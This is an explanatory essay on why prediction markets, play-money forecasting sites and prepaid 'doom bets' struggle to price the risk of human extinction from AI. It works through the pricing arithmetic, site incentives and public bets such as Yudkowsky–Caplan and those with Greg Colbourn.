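# The doom market problem: can a prediction market price human extinction?

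## Why can someone who bets correctly on extinction not be paid?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade shares that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. People commonly read a share's price as a probability, so a price of 20 cents means a chance of about 20%. The two largest exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, handle billions of dollars a month, though roughly nine-tenths of Kalshi's volume is in sport, according to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026). A smaller site, Manifold, uses play money called mana and lets its users write the questions.

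Some of those questions ask whether something, usually artificial intelligence, will destroy humanity or nearly all of it. Markets on these questions are called doom markets. The simplest kind is an extinction contract, in which the YES share pays $1 if humanity is extinct by a stated date and the NO share pays $1 if it is not. The well-known problem with such a contract is that "no one is left afterward to collect on bets", as Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and longtime advocate of prediction markets, wrote in *Refuge Markets* (2008). The effect of the missing payout on the price is harder to work out, and it is not simply that doom shares are too cheap.

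### How an ordinary share gets its price

Scott Alexander's *Prediction Market FAQ* (2022) uses the example statement "The Democrats will win the next election". Suppose one person pays 75 cents for a YES share and another pays 25 cents for the matching NO share. The exchange holds the dollar until the result is known (the moment of resolution), then pays it to whoever was right, so the winner's profit is the loser's stake.

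Suppose YES trades at 30 cents while a forecaster with a good record puts the chance at 90%. A trader who trusts the forecaster expects each share to pay 90 cents on average, so she buys. Her buying raises the price, and she continues until it reaches 90 cents. If the price had started above 90 cents, she would have bought NO instead, which would have lowered it. Alexander tested this by spending $200 of play money to push a Manifold market from 5% to 95%. The market was on whether the site's founder would face a felony charge, and other traders returned it to 5% within an hour.

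Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when this reasoning holds exactly. Give a trader wealth *y*, a belief *q* that the event will happen, and a moderate dislike of risk (logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is equally welcome). At price *p* that trader buys

*y*(*q* − *p*) / *p*(1 − *p*)

shares. The number is zero when belief equals price, negative (she sells) when the price is too high, and it grows with her wealth. Set all the buying equal to all the selling, and the price comes out as the average belief of the traders, or as a wealth-weighted average if rich and poor traders believe different things. Other attitudes to risk typically shift the result by less than a percentage point when beliefs do not vary much.

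The model also assumes, in one sentence of the paper, that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the bet. That is roughly true for an election, but extinction violates the assumption about as thoroughly as any event could.

### The two sides of an extinction contract

Someone who buys YES at price *p* loses *p* if humanity survives. If humanity does not, the share entitles a dead person to a dollar from another dead person. There is no value of *q*, however high, at which holding that share to the end makes money. Even a trader who is certain of extinction next year has a better use for four cents, which is to spend them. (Getting the money to the pessimist in advance is possible, but it takes a different kind of bet.)

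The NO side looks healthier, since NO buyers can collect. A NO share costs 1 − *p* and pays $1 in every world that still has people in it. The buyer's alternative is to put the same money somewhere else, at a yearly return *r*, for the *T* years until resolution. Both the share and the other investment are worthless after extinction, so their average payoffs are:

- NO share: (1 − *q*) × 1
- Other investment: (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*T*

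The factor (1 − *q*) appears in both and cancels. A trader who puts the risk at 1% and a trader who puts it at 60% face the same comparison and reach the same decision, which is to buy NO whenever

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*

Suppose money invested elsewhere returns 5% a year. On a contract that resolves in one year, NO is worth buying when YES costs more than 1 − 1/1.05, or about 5 cents. On a ten-year contract, the limit is about 39 cents. Above the limit, buyers of NO profit if humanity survives, and their buying pushes the price of YES back down. Below it, NO earns less than an index fund, and YES never pays. A ten-year contract could therefore sit at 3 cents or 30 cents for years, and nobody could profit from correcting the price by buying either share and holding it to the end.

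This derivation oversimplifies by treating saving as the only use for money, when people can also spend it. Someone who expects the world to end soon has good reason to spend, and if enough people expected this, the return on savings would have to rise to persuade them to save. The risk of extinction can therefore affect *r*. But it would then affect the price of every long-term investment, so there would be little reason to look for it in the extinction contract in particular.

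### What locked-up money does to a price

The cost of waiting distorts ordinary markets too. Alexander points out that if stocks return 5% a year, nobody gains by correcting a 4% error in a market that resolves in a year. The problem is worse for longer-term questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist in 2050.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, measured the effect on Polymarket. They treat the price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. To isolate the discount, they selected contracts with little doubt left about the outcome, where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and did not later reverse. The best-priced of these implied that traders wanted an average yearly return of between 3% and 7%, depending on the cutoff. Near-certain shares tended to look more underpriced the longer they had to run, and correcting for the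 discount removed 48–88% of that tendency.

One example is a market that asked "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" For months, NO traded at around 96 cents. A buyer of $1,000 of NO at that price stood to make about 4.2%, but only after leaving the money on the exchange for most of a year, and many people had better uses for it. YES therefore cost about 4 cents, even though almost no trader thought the event had a 4% chance of happening.

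That market is a useful control for the extinction contract because the NO buyer makes the same calculation in both. With a year to run and a 5% return available elsewhere, YES on extinction can also stay at 4 cents, whether the risk is zero or 40%.

Exchanges have begun to compensate people for waiting. Kalshi pays interest on the money it holds, and Polymarket pays a 4% reward on some long-running positions. In an ordinary market, this should bring prices closer to probabilities. Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain shares trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, although the two exchanges differ in many other ways. In an extinction contract, these payments do harm, because the price can be above zero only if locking up money has a cost. If the exchange paid as much as other investments, waiting would cost nothing, the limit in the formula would fall to zero, and NO buyers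 would gain by selling YES down to zero, whatever the risk of extinction.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Most disasters that people bet on would leave somebody alive to collect. The question then is what the winnings would buy. Let a dollar after the catastrophe be worth *m* times a dollar now. A YES buyer risks *p* to win 1 − *p*. The loss comes in the undamaged world, with probability 1 − *q*, and counts in full. The win comes in the damaged world, with probability *q*, and each dollar of it counts for only *m*. Leaving the cost of waiting aside, she breaks even when *qm*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p*, which gives a fair price of

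*p* = *qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

The formula is easier to grasp as odds: the odds implied by the price are the true odds multiplied by *m*.

| True probability | *m* = 2 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.01 | *m* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5¢ | 5¢ | 0.5¢ | 0.05¢ | 0 |
| 20% | 33¢ | 20¢ | 2.4¢ | 0.25¢ | 0 |
| 50% | 67¢ | 50¢ | 9.1¢ | 1¢ | 0 |

The column for *m* = 2 is there because money can be worth more after a mild disaster than before it. A dollar matters more to people who have lost their jobs in a depression, so people will pay extra beforehand for a bet that pays out in one, which pushes its price above the probability. Past some level of destruction the effect reverses, because shops are empty, the currency may be worthless, and the exchange may be gone.

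Inferring the risk from a price in the table is harder, because the same price fits very different risks. A price of 2.4 cents fits a 2.4% risk of something that leaves the economy intact, a 20% risk if money would keep a tenth of its value, and a 71% risk if it would keep a hundredth. No one knows *m* for a nuclear war or an AI disaster, and it differs from person to person. An Australian who expects the local banks to stay open after a war in the northern hemisphere should pay more for a YES share than a New Yorker with the same beliefs about the war.

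### Could the pessimist sell before the end?

One reply is that traders can sell their shares before the market resolves. A pessimist can buy YES at 3 cents, sell at 30 cents when the danger becomes obvious, and spend the money before the catastrophe. A commenter on Hanson's *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* made the same point about financial markets in general, saying that traders price extreme risks on the assumption that they can "bail out before it hits".

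Whoever holds the share when extinction happens gets nothing. A buyer who knew extinction was a day away would therefore pay nothing for the share, and a buyer two days away, foreseeing this, would pay nothing either. Repeating the argument for each earlier day brings today's price to zero. However, real traders don't know which day will be the last, and they do buy shares they think are worthless in the hope of reselling them.

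The Jesus market shows them at it. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025), Eric Neyman asked why anyone was paying 3 cents for YES, and passed on the theory of a friend who trades on Polymarket. The buyers were betting that holders of NO would later want their cash back for more exciting markets, and would accept a worse price to get it. This had already worked once. In late October 2024, YES shares on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky and similar safe states cost around 0.3 cents. On election day they reached about 1.5 cents, because NO holders were desperate for cash to bet elsewhere. Buyers made five times their money on an outcome to which Neyman gave a chance of one in a thousand. (Another trader who knew the big YES holders in the Jesus market told Twitter that the theory was only part of the story, and that Polymarket's rewards for posting offers were the rest.)

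In the 2026 edition of the market, YES was trading near 2.5 cents when a side market opened on whether that price would go above 5 cents. Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket* reported that people then bought YES to try to win the side bet. The price peaked at 4.7 cents on February 10, according to InGame, and trading on the side market exceeded $665,000. The implied probability of the Second Coming had nearly doubled without any new evidence about whether it would happen.

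If later buyers will react to bad news about AI, a trader who foresees the news can profit by buying first and reselling to them, and the price will reflect some of her foresight. But she is paid for predicting what other traders will do. She would earn the same if a surge in the demand for cash or a side bet had moved the price, and a reader looking at the price cannot tell which of these was the cause. Traders in ordinary shares also try to predict each other, but shares eventually produce a payout that the speculation has to agree with, which a correct bet on extinction never does.

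### Slow endings, and traders who bet to warn

Extinction might also take years. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a short post on betting about existential risk, gives the example of a nuclear winter that sets off a series of failures, and notes that markets would probably, but not certainly, collapse afterward. This possibility qualifies the claim that the dead cannot collect, and raises *m* in the formula above from zero to a small positive number. It does little to help holders of the contract, which pays when extinction happens, not when it becomes inevitable. Rewording the contract to pay earlier would help, but the market would then be pricing a different event.

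To raise *m* directly, Hanson proposed trading tickets to a stocked shelter, because a place in a shelter, unlike a dollar, becomes more valuable as disaster approaches. One of his readers replied that whoever was in power would confiscate the tickets. The tickets would also be useless in a catastrophe that the shelter would not survive.

Another reply doesn't rely on profit. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives this century*, a market on how likely experts in 2100 will think humanity's survival was, thinks there is a good case that people already have "a very strong incentive to provide accurate information" when it might avert the destruction of everything they value. Some traders surely feel this incentive, and a pessimist might well spend $50 on YES as a kind of donation to public awareness.

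But nobody has a reason to check that trader's work. In the felony market, strangers undid Alexander's manipulation because they could profit by doing so. If somebody pushes an extinction contract down from 20 cents to 2, anyone who pushes it back up has to buy YES and will never be paid. If a sincere pessimist pushes it up, profit-seekers will bet against them only if the price exceeds the limit set by the cost of waiting. Below that limit, the price is set by whoever cares most or has the most free time. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, a post announcing several such questions on Manifold, called them "mana-weighted polls", which seems right. A poll can be worth reading, but unlike people who bet on an election, its respondents have not had to risk anything on being correct.

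### Too low, or uninformative?

The complaint that a doom market's price is too low and the complaint that it carries little information have different causes and need different remedies, though people who distrust these markets tend to confuse the two.

The market price is too low for a survivable catastrophe with a small *m*, and for extinction when the risk is very large. If the true ten-year risk of extinction were 60%, buyers of NO would still hold the price at or below 39 cents. But when the risk is small, the price can be too high. If the true risk of extinction next year is one in a thousand, the cost of waiting can keep YES at 4 cents, which is forty times too high.

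A price that is wrong by a known amount is still useful. Gebele and Matthes can divide a Polymarket price by their estimated discount to get closer to the traders' beliefs, because the price reflects those beliefs. Anyone who knew *m* could do the same for a contract on nuclear war. The extinction contract's price can't be corrected this way, because the probability of extinction dropped out when (1 − *q*) cancelled. What remains reflects interest rates, the demand for cash and the opinions of people willing to lose money. The price may happen to be close to the true probability, but we can't find out by adjusting it.

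More trading would not obviously fix this. Asterisk's analysis found that among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with higher volume were more accurate. But more trading improves an ordinary market by adding people who profit from correcting its errors, while in an extinction contract it adds people who profit from buying NO above the limit.

Traders also cannot learn from experience. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that a wealth-weighted price may improve over time if those who judge well grow richer and so count for more. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* explains that this fails for extinction because people who overestimate the risk lose their money gradually, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the event occurs. If the true risk is 10% a year and a new one-year contract opens every January, humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving ten years. If it does survive,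 the traders who estimated the risk correctly and bought YES will have lost all ten bets, while those who thought the risk was zero will have won every time.

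## What do the existing numbers on AI doom measure?

The most quoted extinction figures come from Manifold and Metaculus, two sites where nobody stakes dollars. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that tracks one user's markets, listed "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" at 14%, with 814 traders. On Metaculus, which awards points, about 1,700 people had answered jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) by November 2025, and the forecast was 1%. The Metaculus question covers extinction from any cause, including AI, so its figure should be the larger of the two, but it is only one-fourteenth of Manifold's.

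The two crowds differ, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The sites also reward different things.

### Manifold and the price of making a point

Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana and sells more, but does not convert mana back into cash. Manifold says in its FAQ that traders compete for "social prestige and a sense of progression". Nobody would be alive to enjoy either after extinction, so play money does not solve the payout problem. It does make stating an opinion cheaper. A pessimist who would not give up $500 to say that AI is dangerous may give up 500 mana, and an optimist has less reason to bet against them when the profit cannot be cashed out. An extinction contract therefore probably trades at a higher price on Manifold than it would on Polymarket or Kalshi, where a sincere YES buyer would be giving up real money.

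Distant dates weaken the market further. Someone who buys NO on the 2100 question at 86 mana collects 100 mana in about 73 years, a return of 0.2% a year. If she can earn 5% a year on other questions, NO is worth holding only at a price below about 3 mana, which corresponds to a YES price above 97.

Markets with nearer dates have the same problem. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) reports that about a year earlier, Manifold had shown a 30% chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030, and attributes this to the long wait for payment. The arithmetic supports that explanation. With a little over six years to run, a NO share bought at 70 cents returned slightly less than 6% a year, and a decent trader could earn more elsewhere on the site.

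Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety who thinks AI very likely to kill everyone, tried to get round the problem with a market on the same question that ends early. In 2027, with the answer still unknown, the market resolves to "N/A", which cancels it and returns everyone's mana. Until then, a trader can buy YES, wait for bad news and sell at a higher price. But under Manifold's rules a cancellation also takes back any profit from selling early, so she has only borrowed her winnings to bet with elsewhere. (The FAQ now tells users not to create markets that rely on being cancelled.)

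*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an older comparison of forecasts, found Yudkowsky's market at 13% and a very similar one by another user, Martin Randall, at 5%. Randall's market runs to the end, so the usual incentive to buy NO may have lowered its price. People who share Yudkowsky's views may also have been more likely to find his market. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. It also found markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all between 12% and 13%. If these prices were probabilities, AI would pose almost no danger between 2060 and 2150. It seems more likely that traders had a number in mind for "AI kills everyone" and paid little attention to the date.

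Sometimes the prices directly contradict each other. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves NO if even one human is alive on January 1, 2030. A trader called jack noticed that it was trading below Randall's market on AI wiping out humanity, and blamed the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed one. In an election market, a trader could correct this by buying YES on the broad question and NO on the narrow one, because the two bets together cannot lose money. In an extinction market, the YES bet never pays, so the contradiction can persist.

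Jack did find one way for YES to pay out. Only biological humans count under the market's wording, so if everyone had been uploaded to computers and Manifold were still running, YES holders could collect.

### What the loans do

Manifold has tried to reduce the cost of waiting by lending traders their stakes back. An earlier system made interest-free loans at what Manifold users describe as a "speed" of 1% a day. If that means each day's loan was 1% of the stake still tied up, traders got half their stake back after 69 days and about 97% after a year.

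The site later dropped the loans, then restored them. Manifold's January announcement, *New financial system* (2026), added a second kind of loan at 0.03% interest a day, which one user calculated as 11.57% a year. It also offered 5% yearly interest on open bets, but Manifold soon withdrew this, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. By April 2026, free loans were 1% to 3% of a position's value each day. Free users could borrow no more than the value of their holdings after debts, and no more than 5% of that value against any one market.

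Loans of this kind remove only part of the cost. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* considers a trader who values mana tomorrow 1% less than mana today, and calculates that making a 100-mana bet on a coin flip loses her the equivalent of 6.6 mana with loans, but only 0.07 with daily interest. A loan could remove the whole cost only by returning the entire stake at once. The caps also bring back some of the cost. One user who had hit the limit complained of having no mana to invest in a three-year market with returns above 5%.

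On an extinction question, more generous loans would push the YES price down towards zero, as interest payments do. They would also reduce the cost of being right, because a YES buyer gets much of her stake back within months and never repays it if the world ends. If she is sure that will happen before 2030, she can bet borrowed mana on any question that resolves later without worrying about the debt. But she would earn nothing for being right, and mana would be of little use to her in the meantime.

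### Metaculus and the missing half of the score

Metaculus forecasters enter a probability instead of buying shares, so they don't tie up money while they wait for a question to resolve. But Metaculus rewards accurate forecasts with points, and no one would be alive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction.

The site builds its points on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Take someone who believes the risk of extinction is 20% and is deciding whether to say so or to say 1%:

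| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if it does not | Her average, counting both | Her average, counting survival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 | −0.18 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 | −0.01 |

On an ordinary question, forecasters are scored whether or not the event happens. Someone who believes a disaster has a 20% chance scores best on average by saying so, because a forecast of 1% would be penalized heavily if the disaster happened. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to apply that penalty. Counting only the scores given if humanity survives, 1% does better than 20%, and zero does better than both. One Metaculus user described the strategy in a half-joking comment: give the lowest probability allowed and collect the points if humanity survives, since no one will be interested in the result if it doesn't.

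Metaculus encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on questions where extinction biases the incentives. This may work better than it sounds, because the reward for lying is only about a fifth of a point on the scale above and doesn't arrive until January 2100. Most people who answer lose little by being honest. But the long delay also removes most of the reward for thinking hard, and asking forecasters for more effort is less likely to work than asking them for honesty.

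The forecasts are confusing. lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) had a forecast of 2% from 76 people in October 2025, twice the forecast for extinction from all causes. The two forecasts are just about compatible, since a few thousand people might survive. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which asks about the period after human-level AI arrives, had 70 forecasters in October 2024, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. A minority must have given very high numbers, which have almost no effect on the site's headline figure because it is a median.

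The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a worse conflict. At the time, the main extinction question on Metaculus stood at 0.3%, while a chain of other Metaculus questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% before 2100. Both could be right only if at most one in forty such collapses ended in extinction, yet forecasters on another question had put that chance at 40%. By November 2025 the forecasts had moved closer together, to 1% for extinction and 22% for extinction after a collapse, which would fit a collapse risk of about 4.5%. But only 44 people had answered the second question, and no one earns anything by making the two forecasts agree.

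### How large is the bias?

People who use these sites disagree about how far to discount the numbers. The commenter under Kendiukhov's post who called the markets "mana-weighted polls" wanted readers to interpret them with care. Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user who writes questions about smaller AI disasters, is more critical, saying in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that the extinction prices "aren't very informative".

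One counterargument is that people mostly answer in good faith, and that the results resemble what experts say when they aren't betting. Business Insider reported in 2024 that a survey of 2,700 AI researchers gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction. Randall's market also stood at 5%.

The resemblance is still some evidence of what participants believe. If traders had seriously followed their incentives, prices for near dates would have been much closer to zero, and forecasts on Metaculus would be zero. The actual numbers are higher, so many participants must be reporting something like an opinion. This is compatible with calling the market a poll, since people can answer polls honestly.

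The match between the market and the survey is looser than it looks. Randall's question ended in 2030, while the survey's question had no such deadline and also covered disasters in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Manifold has also shown 5%, 13%, 14% and 30% at various times, so almost any survey result would be close to one of its prices. Traders have read the surveys too, and if they copy the experts, the resulting agreement is no evidence that the experts are right.

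Shendruk (2026) discusses that last doubt in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Her example is the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk objects that such a number, usually called a p(doom), sounds scientific and lends authority to the claim, although no data support it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted by Business Insider, puts the chance at 99.9% within a hundred years. Even if we take both people seriously, averaging their numbers, or letting others bet mana on the average, may not produce a measurement.

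A more modest defence is that changes in a forecast can be informative even when its level is not. For example, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* says that if the forecasts fall when governments sign a treaty, that is a sign the treaty helps. This inference seems right for a poll whose respondents stay the same and pay attention. It is less reliable on Manifold, where a price can also move because the site has changed its loan rules.

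### Paying people without knowing the answer

If no one can score forecasts against the outcome, perhaps they could be scored against something else. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and colleagues, 2021) proposed using other people's forecasts. The method puts skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If forecasters cannot talk to the other group and expect its members to be capable and sincere, their best guess at its median is often their best guess at the truth. On questions that later resolved, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by ordinary scoring.

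The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and 80 experts. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what each group would say. For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the groups' forecasts accurately. The median superforecaster put human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so these numbers are historical.

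Months of discussion did little to bring the groups closer to agreement. The essay on aggregated forecasts suggests that people who gave very low numbers may not have understood the alignment problem, and cites as support an account by Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster. It notes that this reading may be biased, and concludes that it is unclear whether the tournament can teach us anything.

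Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) went further in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. In their design, people give forecasts one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and after every forecast the market may end at random. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome. If it is *r*, someone who said *q* receives a score of

*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*)

while the last few forecasters get a flat fee. This is the logarithmic score with its missing half restored. The penalty for ignoring extinction returns, weighted by what a later person believes in place of what happens. Suppose the last forecast is 5%. Saying 5% earns −0.20, saying 1% earns −0.24 and saying 20% earns −0.29, so shading the number down to 1% no longer pays. The authors show that honest forecasting can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains much by departing from it while the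 others are honest. The argument depends on the later forecaster knowing more than the earlier ones.

Both methods can be carried out while everyone is alive, which makes them a real improvement on a contract that never pays. But they reward forecasters for agreeing with each other and never check the agreed number against anything outside the group, so that number is only as good as the forecasters' judgment. If the forecaster who believes the risk is 20% knows that the other group will say 1%, reciprocal scoring rewards her for predicting 1%. A self-resolving market gives her the same incentive if she expects later forecasters to say 1% whatever she tells them. Had she known that everyone would settle on 60%, either method would have rewarded her for saying 60%.

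People may defer to other forecasters without being paid to. A biologist who took part in the 2022 tournament said afterwards that they had little to contribute on the AI questions, so they went with what everyone else was predicting.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved, allowing a rare check on the consensus. In one, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who expected it in 2022 would have lost points for saying so.

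## Does paying the pessimist in advance solve the problem?

A bet on extinction can pay the pessimist if the optimist hands over the money before the event. The pessimist spends it, and if the world is still here on an agreed date, the pessimist repays it with something extra. People have made several of these prepaid bets with real money and published the terms.

The arrangement does fix the missing payout. But a prepaid bet is also a loan, and most of its problems come from that.

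### From gold to "uninsurance"

Yudkowsky proposed an early version in August 2007. Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, then receives two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped to build a whole market this way. Hanson objected that the market would only reproduce interest rates, which already measure how people trade money now for money later, for many reasons. Yudkowsky eventually agreed, calling the objection "a bit knockdown" in *Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 thread on the forum LessWrong.

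That thread was about a 2012 Econlib post by the economist Garett Jones, who gave the idea a better name, an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist collects the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. For $1 today, Jones suggested promising $2 in twelve years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without, which work out at about 6% and 12% a year. The difference is a rough allowance for default risk, the chance that the world survives and the pessimist still doesn't pay. Jones told would-be prophets that the real obstacle was "your own trustworthiness", not the apocalypse.

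A few people had already tried this. LessWrong's *bets registry* lists a bet between Yudkowsky and a user called MixedNuts in which one side gets $100 in 2012 and repays $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if life on Earth is still recognisably the same. Whoever took the $100 was borrowing at 0.7% a year after inflation, which is a good deal even for someone who isn't worried about the world.

### The 2017 bet

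The best-known prepaid bet is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Uploaded minds don't count, and neither does an argument that we are all living in a simulation. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir if the heir inherits more than $200, and Caplan's heirs can collect. If the debt didn't pass to an heir, somebody who merely expected to die young could take the pessimist's side. Caplan also wins if a human deliberately uses an AI to end the world.

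Yudkowsky and Caplan both warned against reading the bet as a statement of what they believed. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the board game Go and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He was jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world, and the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He added, though, that the world lasting until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for, and that people might draw conclusions from this. Caplan regarded it as mainly a bet that real interest rates, meaning the return on lending after inflation, would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double in thirteen years anyway.

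### How pessimistic does the pessimist have to be?

Let the pessimist receive *A* now and owe *B*, in money of the same purchasing power, after *T* years. If survival were certain, the debt would weigh on her as much as losing *B*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today, because that is the sum that grows into *B* at a real interest rate of *r*. She pays only if the world survives, which she gives a probability of 1 − *q*. On average, then, she breaks even when

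*A* = (1 − *q*) × *B*/(1 + *r*)^*T*

and solving for *q* gives her break-even probability:

*q* = 1 − (*A*/*B*)(1 + *r*)^*T*

If she thinks extinction is more likely than this, the bet is worth taking. For the 2017 terms, the threshold is 50% when *r* is zero, about 35% when it is 2%, and about zero when it is 5.5%. So someone who accepted the bet could have thought extinction by 2030 more likely than not, or could have thought it very unlikely but had a good use for $100.

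The optimist's side is stranger. Caplan gives up *A*, which he could have invested at *r*, and gets *B* back if the world survives and Yudkowsky pays. His probability of extinction cancels, as it did for the buyer of a NO share. Caplan more or less noticed this himself, writing that he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any case. What he does have to worry about is default. If he puts the chance of it at *d*, he breaks even when (1 − *d*)*B* = *A*(1 + *r*)^*T*, or

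*d* = 1 − (*A*/*B*)(1 + *r*)^*T*

The optimist's threshold is the same as the pessimist's. At a 2% interest rate, the 2017 bet suits Yudkowsky if he thinks extinction by 2030 is more than 35% likely, and suits Caplan if he thinks Yudkowsky is less than 35% likely to default. In general, if both sides use the same interest rate, they can find terms that suit them both only when the pessimist's probability of extinction is higher than the optimist's probability that the pessimist will default, whatever the optimist thinks about AI.

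This leaves out most people who worry about AI. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 5% wants $250 in April 2026, with repayment at the start of 2030. At 2% interest, a safe borrower would owe $269. Because of the 5% risk, she is willing to promise up to $283. The lender can therefore earn at most $14 more than on a safe loan, which isn't enough if he suspects a chance of more than one in twenty that she won't pay.

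### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn is the pessimist in most of the later bets. He supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and has offered to bet as much as $250,000.

Colbourn's largest publicly recorded bet is with Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024. The payment is due in January 2028, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice, probably an animal welfare charity.

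In March 2025 a forum user called bruce made a smaller deal of the same kind. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a $5,000 donation to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on that date. A disaster that killed 90% of people would therefore cancel this debt but not the one to Caplan.

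Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced that Colbourn (whose name he spells "Colburn") had accepted "the same terms" as Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $250 in April 2026 and gets $500 after inflation if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The terms are the same except for the time, which has fallen from thirteen years to less than four, and that makes them very different:

| Lender and borrower | Paid now | Owed later | Real yearly rate | Break-even at *r* = 2% | Break-even at *r* = 5.5% |
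|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan to Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 35% | 0% |
| Grilo to Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 46% | 39% |
| Caplan to Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 21% | 46% | 39% |

The deal with bruce also comes to about 21% a year. The total repayment is only one and a half times the donation, but much of it is due early.

Colbourn agreed to borrow at 21% above inflation without being sure that he would never have to repay. He told Grilo that human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom once it arrived, but he put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%, which is only just above break-even at 2% interest. He also gave reasons for betting that don't depend on that number. He wanted to show in public that he was serious, and he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. He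 also expected his own investments, which include start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by then if humanity survived. With that expected return, *r* in the formula is at least 21%, so the break-even probability falls to zero. An investor who expected the same return but thought AI was harmless could have taken the same bet.

### She has to spend the money

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to pay a mortgage after the end of the world either. It differs only in the publicity. *Loans are bets on doom*, a short blog post, compares a prepaid bet to a balloon loan, in which the borrower repays everything at once at the end of the term. A pessimist who gets $100 today and owes $200 in ten years has borrowed at 7.18% a year.

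Someone who expects to die benefits from a loan only if she spends it first. The break-even formula leaves this out because it treats the debt as vanishing with the world. To be certain of paying in 2030, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017, at 2% interest, to receive $100. That $155 would be lost if the world ended, so he would be $55 worse off from the first day, whatever he believed about AI. A commenter on Grilo's post made the same argument to Colbourn, saying it would be better to donate the money to PauseAI directly than to lock up twice as much to get it donated.

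So the pessimist should spend the money rather than save it for the repayment, but a lender can work that out too. One commenter on *Betting on bad futures* observed that believing in doom next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan, and the more sincere she is, the stronger the evidence against her. The usual reply is that she will still have her skills and can go back to work to pay off the debt. Giving her an extra year after the deadline to earn the money would help. This would work for $500, and perhaps for €20,000. But if the loan were large enough to change how she spends her last years, she would probably go bankrupt instead.

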